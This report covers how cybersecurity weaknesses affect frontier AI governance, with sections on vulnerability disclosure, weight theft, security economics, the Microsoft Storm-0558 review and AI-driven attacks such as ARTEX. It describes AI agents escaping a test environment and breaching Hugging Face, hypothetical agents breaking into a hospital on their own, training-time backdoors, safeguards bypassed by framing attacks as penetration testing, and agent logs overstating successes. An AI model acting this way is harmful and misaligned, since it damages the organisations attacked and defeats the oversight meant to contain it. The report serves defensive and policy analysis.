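# Weak cybersecurity practice and the governance of frontier AI systems

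## How cybersecurity and AI governance depend on each other

Cybersecurity protects computers, networks and data from unauthorized use. Frontier AI governance consists of the laws, company policies and public institutions that determine who may build and use the most capable AI models, and on what conditions. Each depends on the other. Developers limit who can use a model with passwords, servers and network barriers, so an intruder who gets past those can bypass the limit. The damage someone can do by misusing a model also depends a good deal on the software they use it to attack, much of which is old and lacks fixes released months ago.

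### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the system's owner did not allow. Causes include coding defects, design and configuration choices, and unexpected interactions between systems, according to *Vulnerability*, a reference page from CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that helps people handle such flaws.

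An imaginary company makes remote-access gateways, the machines through which staff log in to an employer's network from home. One of its programmers writes code that copies the user's name into a space of 64 characters in memory, but forgets to check the name's length. Nobody notices, because real names fit. But an attacker who sends a name of several hundred characters overwrites the neighbouring memory, and with some care he can choose what goes there and make the gateway run his own instructions. The company sells the gateway to a few thousand customers, including a hospital.

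The orderly way to deal with such a flaw is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides into phases. A researcher finds the flaw and reports it privately to the vendor (the maker of the product), or to an outside coordinator if necessary. The vendor checks the report, ranks it against others it has received, and then writes and tests a fix, usually a patch (replacement code). The researcher and the vendor tell the public only after the fix is ready. Announcing a flaw before then can help attackers, who can exploit it at once while customers can only wait. But keeping it secret is also risky, because someone else may find it, and a leak becomes more likely the longer the secret is kept and the more parties share it.

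Along the way, the flaw receives an entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the common international list of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the list, and the non-profit MITRE runs it. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, an authorised body, which may be the vendor itself, first reserves an identifier and later publishes it with a description and at least one public reference. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported that the list held 327,000 records in April 2026, of which 48,171 dated from 2025. Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) reported that the count for 2026 alone had passed 100,000 by 18 November. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*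 (2026), whose forecast was soon exceeded, attributed most of the rise to AI tools that hunt for flaws and some of it to cataloguers filling in old records.

The hospital remains vulnerable after the vendor's announcement until someone there installs the fix. From the day of publication, the flaw is an n-day, meaning a vulnerability that is publicly known, usually with a fix available, but still present on systems that have not installed it. If attackers had used the flaw before the vendor published its fix, it would have been a zero-day. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023.

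To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that works against a real system. The fix for an n-day helps attackers develop one, because comparing the old version with the new one shows which lines changed and so where the flaw was. Greig (2026), in *Google*, an article on the findings of Google's threat analysts, described how quickly attackers can begin exploiting a disclosed flaw. An AI research agent working on its own found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven.

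Attackers never exploit most flaws. CISA lists those they do exploit in a separate catalog, the KEV (Known Exploited Vulnerabilities) catalog. To be included, a flaw must have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that attackers have used it or tried to, and a clear remedy. Attacks on decoy machines count as evidence, but scanning for vulnerable machines and proofs of concept (demonstration code that researchers send to vendors) do not. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, guidance on a directive to federal agencies, estimated from data going back to 2019 that attackers had used fewer than 4 percent of known vulnerabilities. They used 42 percent of those on the day of disclosure and 75 percent within 28 days. A hospital that took four weeks over every fix would therefore still be vulnerable when attackers first used three quarters of the exploited flaws. The figures are several years old, but they show why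 speed matters mainly for the few flaws that attackers use.

### Models, weights and copies

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given date. When training ends, its developer has a set of files containing the model weights, which are numbers adjusted during training until the model gives useful answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the files costs almost nothing by comparison, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer.

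Many developers keep their models' weights on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet. This improves safety because the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse, close an account, or correct a fault for every user at once. Bengio and colleagues give the example of experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it runs, to generate code that antivirus programs will miss. The provider can easily disrupt this malware by suspending the attacker's account.

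A developer can't control a copy of its model on someone else's machine. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and Bengio and colleagues describe such a release as irreversible. A hosting site can take the files down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already saved them can keep them or pass them on. They can also retrain the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Theft has the same result, except that the thief may get a more capable model than any publicly available and has no reputation to protect. A software vendor can send out new code to fix a flawed product, but an AI developer can't send out anything that would disable a stolen copy. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of anyone stealing a model's weights.

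### What the tools of governance assume about security

The main tools that governments and developers have for controlling frontier models all depend on certain computer security conditions being met. These conditions often go unstated.

| Tool | How it works | What has to hold for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The developer or an outside body measures what a model can do before the public can use it. | The test environment keeps the model in, and no one copies or alters the model beforehand. |
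| Restricted release | The developer gives a model, or its full cyber abilities, only to selected users. | Outsiders cannot steal the weights or take over a selected user's account. |
| Export controls | A government bars sales of advanced AI chips or related technology to certain countries. | Those who cannot buy the chips cannot steal what others have trained on them. |
| Safety frameworks | A developer sets out in advance which capabilities call for which safeguards. | The model stays on machines where the developer can apply the safeguards. |
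| Incident reporting | A developer tells a public authority about serious failures and breaches. | The developer notices the breach, and the intruder has not erased the records of it. |
| Pauses | A developer stops training or deploying a model until better safeguards are ready. | No one else holds a copy with which to carry on. |

AI governance's dependence on cybersecurity is clearest in companies' safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Under its own framework, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because its tests could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of knowledge about weapons. Such safeguards include filters on a model's inputs and outputs, but a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters.

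Restricted release is also difficult because each selected user is another organisation whose staff and passwords have to be trustworthy. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early use of its Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws, had 40 members in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A rival also doesn't always need the weights to copy a model's abilities. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a US House subcommittee by the head of an industry body for AI developers, warned of adversarial distillation, in which someone collects a strong model's answers on a large scale, against the provider's terms, and trains another model on them. The new model gains the abilities without the safeguards. A developer can only stop this if it can tell such a customer from an ordinary one.

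Testing could also miss a backdoor planted by an intruder who interfered with training. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, so testers would be unlikely to find it. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but Bengio and colleagues say it is unproven whether such tampering is feasible in practice. Weak security can undermine incident reporting too. Developers that signed the European Union's Code of Practice, including OpenAI and Google, have committed to reporting serious incidents to the EU AI Office, but they cannot report a theft they have not noticed.

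### Three links

**Insecure software increases the harm a given model can do.** Suppose a company releases a fix for its network gateway in March, but a hospital still hasn't installed it by July. Installing it means restarting the gateway, which on-call doctors use at night, and the hospital's two network staff are busy with other work. A criminal downloads a publicly available model and uses it to compare the old and new versions of the gateway's software and produce a working exploit. If the hospital had installed the fix, the exploit would not have worked there. Testing the model alone therefore cannot establish how dangerous its release would be, because the danger also depends on how many such gateways remain unpatched.

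Automation also changes who is worth attacking. Meserole told the subcommittee that small, thinly defended operators in healthcare, water, energy and local government may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort in the past, but probably will be as AI does more of the work. In *Scaling Intelligence*, an opinion piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen argues more broadly that security planners assumed for thirty years that sophisticated attacks would remain expensive.

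It is not yet clear how much harm this has caused, despite the sharp rise in new CVE entries. In July 2026, Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reported no rise in exploited flaws in the KEV catalog, although discoveries were on course to double. By the end of September, however, Greig reported that Google's analysts had counted 141 flaws that attackers had exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The findings may both be right, because the two lists have different entry criteria and cover different months. Either way, any rise in exploited flaws is small compared with the rise in disclosures. Google's analysts attributed the increase they found to the rapid use of high-risk flaws rather than to new zero-days. They also thought that attackers might find it easier to have AI tools work from published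 patches, which is the risk the hospital faces.

**Weak security at AI developers lets thieves use models without the restrictions meant to contain them.** Now suppose that a developer has a much stronger model, one that can find flaws nobody has reported. It restricts the model to a few dozen software makers, including the gateway company, so they can fix their products first. The hospital benefits from this arrangement without knowing about it. Then an intruder breaks into the developer and copies the weights. He may even have come in through the same make of gateway, since an AI developer can buy the same network equipment as a hospital. The developer's restriction doesn't limit what he does with the copy. This time the March fix would not be enough to protect the hospital, because he can use the stolen model to search the gateway's code for other flaws. The research organisation RAND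 grades protection against such theft on a scale from SL1 (protection against amateurs) to SL5 (protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states).

**AI agents can break into insecure systems on their own.** An AI agent is a system built on a model that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Suppose a developer is testing how well an agent can hack, in an environment that should have no route to the internet but has a gap. The agent gets out, comes across the hospital's gateway, and breaks in because the machine behind it is useful for its task. No criminal needs to be involved, and nobody has to choose the hospital as a target. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face.

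The hospital might be slow to understand what had happened. Nguyen points out that access systems are designed for identities that belong to people, and are not designed to check whether an agent's actions match what its operator intended. If the agent logs in with a nurse's password, the gateway records the login as the nurse's.

The three cases need different remedies. Installing the March patch at the hospital would have stopped the criminal with the downloaded model, and it might have stopped the stray agent, unless the agent was capable enough to find another way in. It could not have prevented the theft of the weights from the developer, though the same patch on the developer's network might have, if the thief got in through the flaw it fixes. Stronger security and tighter test environments at the developer would address the theft and the escape, but they would not stop a criminal using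 a model that anyone can download.

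## Why insecure software is sold and stays in use

The gateway company could have avoided its flaw, since programmers have known for decades to check the length of a name before copying it into memory. The hospital, too, could have installed the March fix in April. Economists who study security explain such failures mainly by asking who pays for security and who suffers without it. *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), a short paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, argues that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical shortcomings do.

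### Who pays when software fails

Anderson's first example was cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and banks there grew careless until they suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud although they spent less on security. Other differences between the countries may have contributed, but a shortage of money can't explain the fraud, because the banks that spent more had more of it.

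Much of the loss from insecure software falls on people who neither made it nor chose it. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist Hal Varian about attacks in which criminals flood a website with traffic from many hijacked private computers. A computer's owner might happily pay $100 to protect himself from viruses, but would hardly pay $1 to stop his machine being used against Amazon. Anderson and Moore later compared insecure machines to air pollution, since the people who connect them to the internet do not bear the full consequences. If criminals break into a hospital through its gateway, patients lose appointments and perhaps their privacy, while the company that sold the gateway may lose only one customer. Software licences commonly disclaim liability for such losses, so the hospital may recover little from the company unless the law overrides those terms.

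Buyers could still reward careful companies if they could recognise them, but often they can't. Anderson illustrated the problem with a standard example from economics, in which 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect an even chance of either will offer $2,000, but nobody will sell a good car at that price. Once buyers notice this, the price falls to $1,000. A gateway company that spends an extra year checking its code has the same problem as the seller of a good car. It has to charge more than its rivals, but the hospital can't see what the extra money buys. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a theoretical paper published by the Bank of Canada, reaches a similar result for firms that hold their clients' data. Firms in its model try to signal their security spending to attract business,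 but they still spend too little because clients can't observe it.

Independent testing might solve this, but it matters who hires the tester. Under the Orange Book, an early American scheme, the government evaluated products it would itself rely on. Under a later European scheme, and then the international Common Criteria, the vendor paid a commercial laboratory to evaluate the product and could look for the one that asked the fewest questions. Anderson wrote that the Common Criteria had not worked satisfactorily in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had been involved in. This is one expert's experience of cases already in dispute, so it doesn't show how the scheme performed in general.

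Vendors also have a reason to release products quickly. Many software products become more useful as more people adopt them, and customers who have built their work around one product find it expensive to leave, so an early lead can last. Anderson thought this made it perfectly rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict security controls would also make work harder for outside programmers, whose applications a new platform needs to attract users. Once customers are locked in, even a serious failure may not drive them away. In 2024, Windows Central's *Is the US government lenient on Microsoft's "cascade of security failures"* reported that the US government was still buying Microsoft's products after repeated breaches.

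Getting it right by version 3 is difficult, even for a defender who tests far more than an attacker. Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but there is only a 1 percent chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, which do not follow from its assumptions.) The argument depends on different testers finding different bugs, so it would be weaker if attackers and defenders used similar tools that found the same ones. Defenders also do better when one change removes many bugs. Anderson's example was a new compiler (the program that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions), which might remove a whole class of memory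 errors like the one in the gateway.

### How much a firm will spend

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) worked out how much a firm should spend on protecting a set of information. Their model starts from the loss the firm should expect if it spends nothing extra, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the probability that it succeeds and the damage it would do. Spending lowers the probability that an attack succeeds, but each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before.

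In the simplest version of their model, spending z dollars reduces an expected loss E to E/(αz + 1), where α measures how effective the spending is. Gordon and Loeb use α = 0.00001 per dollar in their examples. At that value the first $100,000 halves the expected loss, and the second $100,000 only brings it down from a half to a third. In the original model E is the firm's own loss, as Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, notes. To bring in Anderson's point about third parties, let E be everyone's loss and let s be the share that falls on the firm. The firm then chooses z to minimise

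sE/(αz + 1) + z.

It should stop spending when one more dollar saves it exactly one dollar of expected loss, that is, when sαE/(αz + 1)² = 1. Solving for z gives

z = (√(sαE) − 1)/α.

The best amount for society is what the firm would spend if it bore the whole loss (s = 1). The table compares that amount with what a firm spends when it bears a quarter of the loss. The figures are made up for illustration.

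| Expected loss without extra spending | Best for society (s = 1) | What the firm spends (s = 0.25) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $607,000 | $254,000 | about $350,000 |
| $10 million | $900,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |

In the first row, the firm spends $254,000, which leaves an expected loss of about $1.4 million. Other people bear more than $1 million of that loss. If the firm had spent $607,000, the total remaining expected loss would have been about $700,000.

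The second row shows what might happen if AI made attacks cheaper and therefore more frequent, doubling the expected loss. The firm spends more, but the gap between its spending and the best amount for society grows by about 40 percent. This assumes AI does not help defenders. If AI tools also made each dollar of security spending twice as effective, the gap would return to about $350,000.

Under the formula, a firm spends nothing extra on security when its own share of the expected loss is below $100,000. Suppose the expected loss from a small clinic's network is $300,000, but the clinic would bear only a quarter of it. The clinic then spends nothing extra, although spending about $73,000 would be best for everyone together. Small operators may therefore neglect security even when they understand the risk.

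Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for two broad families of formulas, a firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss on security. In the simple version used here, the ceiling is 25 percent. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later restatement of the model, mathematicians have since extended the 37 percent result to many more formulas. But the result counts only the firm's own loss, so a firm that used it as a rule for protecting everybody would spend too little.

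The model covers a single period and a single threat, leaves out the fixed cost of starting a security programme, and assumes that the firm cares only about average losses. Gordon and Loeb did not intend it for catastrophic losses or national assets, which rules out some of the cases that worry governments most. They also acknowledged that there is no simple way to estimate the probabilities. The dollar amounts therefore deserve little trust, but under almost any plausible assumptions, a firm that ignores part of the loss has less reason to spend on security. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, also concluded that costs falling on others may lead private firms to underinvest.

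### Security culture at Microsoft

Gordon and Loeb also left out conflicts between a firm's senior managers and its head of security. Such conflicts are part of security culture, meaning the habits, incentives and management priorities that determine whether an organisation does the security work it knows it should do. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and outside experts that investigated major incidents, examined Microsoft's security culture in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

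In May and June 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators linked to the Chinese government, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The group used a stolen signing key to get in. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider issues a token, a small piece of data that proves who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who has that key can make tokens for other people's accounts.

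Microsoft had created this key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced keys for business customers automatically, but replaced those for consumer accounts by hand and only occasionally. After a major cloud outage in 2021 that involved the manual process, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys. It had no automatic system to take over, and nothing to alert staff to an old key still in use.

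A consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. But customers had asked for a single place where their software could look up both consumer and business keys, and Microsoft provided one without properly updating the code that checks tokens. Some applications, including email, then accepted either kind of key. Storm-0558 could therefore use the stolen key to open almost any mailbox on the service.

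The decision to stop replacing keys makes sense in Anderson's terms. Customers notice an outage within minutes and complain to the provider. An old key causes no trouble until someone steals it, and then much of the harm falls on the people whose mail the thief reads.

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its staff had written an alert based on a log of who opened which mailbox, which the department could see only because it paid for a premium licence. British victims had no such log, which made it harder for the UK's cyber agency to check what Microsoft told it. In September 2023 Microsoft said publicly that the key had probably leaked in a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realised it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, and admitted this to the Board in November, but did not correct the public statement until 12 March 2024. When the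 review ended, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Almost any breach looks preventable afterwards, so the Board's better evidence is its comparison with competitors that had acted before the intrusion. After Chinese hackers attacked Google and other firms in 2009, Google automated key replacement where it could and began recording tokens in a database when it issued them, so that a forged token would have no matching record. Amazon and Oracle gave each customer separate keys. At least one major provider already used each protection the Board recommended, so Microsoft could not say they were impractical.

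The Board advised Microsoft to consider putting security ahead of new features and to hold its senior managers responsible. It also wanted every cloud provider to give customers basic security logs free of charge. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility before a House committee for every issue in the review. According to TRT World's *US Congress grills Microsoft over cybersecurity*, he told the committee that the company would link senior executives' bonuses to security and that the equivalent of 34,000 engineers were working full time on the problems.

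Some of the later changes directly address the review. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) reported that by April 2025 Microsoft was checking about 90 percent of its business login tokens with one standard set of code, which should make it harder to repeat the mistake over consumer and business keys. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reported that phishing-resistant login covered 99.97 percent of the company's pairs of users and devices, and that it had removed 1.4 million unused applications. Three of the programme's objectives had reached their target, three were close and twelve had made significant progress, according to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). Most of these figures measure work done, which is easier to count than breaches avoided. They also come from Microsoft itself, whereas the Board had wanted CISA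 to check the large providers' practices every year and publish what it found.

Whether Microsoft has faced serious consequences for poor security is disputed. In May 2026 the American Accountability Foundation, an advocacy group, asked the Justice Department to investigate why the Biden administration had brought fraud cases against other contractors with poor security but never against Microsoft. *DOJ asked to probe whether Biden officials let Microsoft off easy* (2026), an article in the partisan outlet The Blaze, reported the request, which is an allegation and not a finding.

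### Why fixes go uninstalled

Microsoft runs its own cloud and can repair it without asking anyone, but most software runs on customers' machines, and the customers have to install each fix themselves.

The hospital's reasons for waiting until July are common. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and critical infrastructure, describes operators who must keep old systems running continuously, with few opportunities to test changes and too few skilled staff. A fix can also break something that used to work. If the hospital's gateway fails after an update, the doctors on call lose access that night and everyone knows which technician installed it. If the technician waits, probably nothing happens, because attackers never use most flaws. Microsoft showed the same caution after its outage.

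Old equipment is harder to secure. The maker of a medical scanner may no longer issue fixes, or may support the scanner only with its original operating system. Operators also often don't know which components are in the products they use. A flaw may be in a small piece of code that the gateway company took from someone else, and if nobody has given the hospital a list of components, its staff may not realise that an announcement about the flaw concerns them.

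Some of the most vulnerable systems may not be worth the money it takes a firm to protect them. In Gordon and Loeb's second family of formulas, spending does little to protect information that is already extremely exposed. If α, which measures how effective security spending is, equals 0.00001 and the potential loss is $400,000, a firm should spend nothing once an attack has more than about a 70 percent chance of success. The firm might reasonably give up on such a system in its own interest, while intruders keep using it to reach others.

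Measurements suggest that operators take weeks to fix flaws that attackers can start exploiting in days or less. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations had completely fixed only about 54 percent of the flaws it tracked in gateways and similar equipment at the edge of their networks, and that they took a median of 32 days to fix them. According to older figures from CISA, attackers have by then already begun exploiting most of the flaws they will ever exploit.

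Microsoft's annual threat report for 2026 put the median time from discovering a vulnerability in the wild to weaponizing it at "well below 24 hours", according to Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*. The same article cites a 2017 RAND finding that developing an exploit took a median of 22 days, though the two studies measured somewhat different things. Infostart's *Erős jelszó?* (2026), which reports on a Microsoft presentation of the findings, says that repair still takes weeks. InfoCom's *Η AI επιταχύνει τις κυβερνοεπιθέσεις και αυξάνει την πίεση στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026) explains that operators must test each change, coordinate it and introduce it safely across complicated systems. AI may help with some of that work, but a hospital would still have only its quiet hours in which to install changes.

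The number of fixes is also growing. Microsoft's report forecast a record number of disclosed vulnerabilities for 2026, according to Infostart. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief predicts that county water utilities, regional hospitals and school districts will stay unpatched for years because their staff have no time, whatever the largest companies achieve with AI. The piece offers no measurements, but its prediction fits the model above, in which small operators have the least reason to spend. Installing every fix at once would also be a mistake, because hurried fixes cause outages. An operator with two network staff does better to start with the few flaws that attackers are known to use, which is also the idea behind government patching deadlines.

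Faster patching would not stop most break-ins. According to InfoCom, the same Microsoft report found that 73.3 percent of attempts to gain initial access involved people running something harmful, misuse of valid accounts, or phishing and other deception. Even if the hospital installed every fix on the day it was released, it could still lose its data to someone with a nurse's password.

### Flaws in code written by AI

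Programmers increasingly use AI models to write code, which could reduce or increase the number of new security flaws. Studies from 2025 found high rates of insecure AI-generated code, although the rates depend heavily on how the researchers chose the tasks.

Veracode, which sells code-checking tools, gave more than 100 language models 80 programming tasks for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*. Each task could be solved securely or insecurely, and the models produced insecure code in 45 percent of cases. Newer and larger models wrote working code more often, but their code was not much more secure. Veracode has a commercial interest in the result and picked tasks where a known mistake was possible, so the result does not show that 45 percent of all AI-written code is insecure.

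In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked models to complete 392 tasks building the server side of web applications. They tested whether each program worked, then tried to break into it instead of scanning it. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, produced working programs in 62 percent of cases. On average, the researchers could break into about half of the programs that worked. A customer who finds that such a program works has therefore learned little about its security, which is the difficulty Anderson described with used cars.

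*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, tested AI agents on tasks from existing software projects in which human programmers had introduced a vulnerability when they did the same work. One agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working solutions to 61 percent of the tasks but secure ones to only 10.5 percent. The low score shows that agents often fail where people did, but it can't show that agents are worse than people, because the people had failed on every task.

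All three studies tested models that newer ones have since replaced, so the current rates may be lower. AI can also look for flaws in code before anyone sells it. Microsoft has built a system of AI agents that examines a cloud service's code and settings together. Its engineers confirmed more than 90 percent of the problems the system reported, though the company does not say how many the system missed. The gateway company could run a similar check before each release, but it would have to pay for the check and for any delay, and the hospital would still struggle to tell whether the company had run it.

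## How AI turns existing weaknesses into attacks

A tool that can check the gateway's code for flaws before release can also help a criminal look for them afterwards. After finding one, an attacker still has to write a working exploit, get from the first machine he controls to one that holds something valuable, and decide which organisations are worth attacking. AI makes all of these steps easier, though some more than others.

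### The stages of an attack

Finding an unknown flaw in widely used software can take a specialist weeks of reading and testing. An AI model can read the same code much faster, and its user can search many products at once. Anne Neuberger, a former White House security official who now works for an investment firm, said in November 2026 that AI was helping companies find ten times more vulnerabilities (CNA, 2026). She was talking about defenders, but attackers can run the same kind of search on any product whose code they can get.

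Building an exploit usually takes more skill than finding a flaw. An overlong name may only crash the hospital's gateway. To control the machine, an attacker must work out what to send to that version with those settings, and much of this work is trial and error. An AI agent can make an attempt, read the error message and adjust for as long as someone pays for the computing, so the attacker needs less expertise.

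Once a vendor has published a fix, attackers can compare the old and new code instead of searching for the flaw. Google's threat analysts reported that attackers increasingly automate this entire comparison and use the resulting exploits on internet-facing servers, according to The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026).

Once inside, an intruder has to learn how the network is laid out, find more passwords and see what each one opens. A July bulletin from the consulting firm Ankura (2026) described two intrusions in which attackers used AI for this, without new malware or a zero-day. In one, an attacker who already had a stolen login ran a script, apparently written by AI, that listed the network's users, computers and groups. The security firm Huntress attributed the script to a language model partly because the attacker had left placeholder text in it. In the other, an extortionist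 went from first access to broad control of a large company's cloud systems in about 72 hours.

AI's largest effect may be to increase the number of organisations an attacker can afford to target. An attack is profitable on average if the chance of success multiplied by the takings exceeds the cost. Suppose a skilled intruder spends $4,000 worth of time on each target and gets in one time in twenty. He needs to make more than $80,000 from each success, so he ignores small clinics. An agent that costs $50 per target breaks even at $2,000 per success, even if it succeeds only half as often. These hypothetical figures show why Meserole expected attackers to turn to small operators. The security researcher Florian Roth said in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that attackers using agents can afford to examine a small organisation's old services and forgotten web pages closely,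 so obscurity no longer protects it.

### Tests on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well a model can carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated network by itself. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed a complex simulated attack for the institute, and Meserole told Congress that, across a range of tasks, it had the highest success rate for the amount of text it processed.

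Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. If the two versions of Mythos were equally capable, the later one would still lead by three or more successes over 10 per cent of the time by chance. The more important result is that either version could finish at all, because long attacks leave little room for error. If each of the 32 steps has the same chance p of success and the steps are independent, the chance of completing the attack is p³². A model that finishes 3 times in 10 must then succeed at about 96.3 per cent of steps, and one that finishes 6 times in 10 at about 98.4 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often retry one.

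Nobody on the institute's network was watching for intruders or trying to remove them. By the same arithmetic, if defenders had a 5 percent chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, it would get past them at all 32 steps only 19 percent of the time. A model that would otherwise finish 6 times in 10 would then finish about once in nine. But this assumes that someone responds before the next step, and agents may move too quickly for that.

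### ARTEX and the November warnings

Attackers have begun using agentic offensive frameworks, programs that use language models to carry out several stages of a network attack automatically. The best known is ARTEX, which a programmer using the name Autumn-27 published on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. The programmer presented it as a tool for penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone attack its systems to find weaknesses. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so its operator connects it to an outside model and gives ARTEX instructions, which its agents turn into tasks.

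On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX against organisations around the world since at least August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged, administrator-level access in under three hours. The FBI also said that people with little expertise could use ARTEX for sophisticated attacks, and that it was particularly good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services. In one campaign, attackers took personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

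Most of these attackers did not need the strongest models. The FBI found that they mainly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, which were cheap, capable enough and showed no visible safeguards when the operator presented the work as penetration testing. ARTEX's author removed the original from GitHub in October, but copies continued to circulate. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports that researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet by early November, though nobody knows how many belonged to criminals.

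Amazon's threat analysts watched what they believed were ARTEX agents attack decoy systems in October and early November. The agents were looking for credentials for commercial AI services, and their operators used stolen credentials to fund further searches. Someone else would therefore pay even the $50 in the example above. Amazon could not verify the successes the agents reported elsewhere, so an agent's log may overstate its success, which would inflate any estimate of harm based on such logs.

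CISA issued its own alert on 30 November. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure, but did not give a number. CISA said the frameworks let attackers work faster, against more organisations and by more routes, but did not change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they targeted. This matches what Ankura described in July. It also means that the usual defences still work, and CISA recommended several, including stronger logins and patching in the order set by its Directive 26-04. The alert is less informative about undetected attacks, which might rely on newer methods.

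The agents are easy to notice, at least for now, because their operators have chosen speed over stealth. They produce bursts of traffic and run into decoys. But Roth said that although an alert may arrive within seconds, the decision to shut down a working system can still take an hour. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos described someone at a small water utility who receives an alert at two in the morning and has to work out what he can disconnect without cutting off the water. At the hospital in the earlier example, a three-hour intrusion could begin and end while both network staff were asleep.

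### The ConnectWise break-in

The best-documented ARTEX campaign shows how much an attacker can gain from an ordinary weakness. ConnectWise sells software to firms that manage other businesses' computers. Its Cloud Backup service copies customers' email and files from Microsoft 365 using standing access to each customer's tenant, the customer's own area of Microsoft's cloud. In October 2026 attackers stole one of the service's credentials. It worked in every tenant that had approved the service, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026).

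Microsoft attributed the campaign to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reported that the group had also made more than 151,000 password guesses on 327 accounts at eight organisations, peaking at 2,900 a minute. Every guess failed, and nearly 98 percent of the activity ran into account lockouts. The ConnectWise credentials let the agents try to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants without any user's password.

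Not all of those 2,250 attempts led to break-ins. Huntress first confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants. A day later it had found successful sign-ins at more than 300 and activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000. In one tenant, a ConnectWise application gave itself the highest administrator role and added new credentials, valid until 2028, to two other applications. The new credentials would have let the attackers return after ConnectWise cancelled the stolen one.

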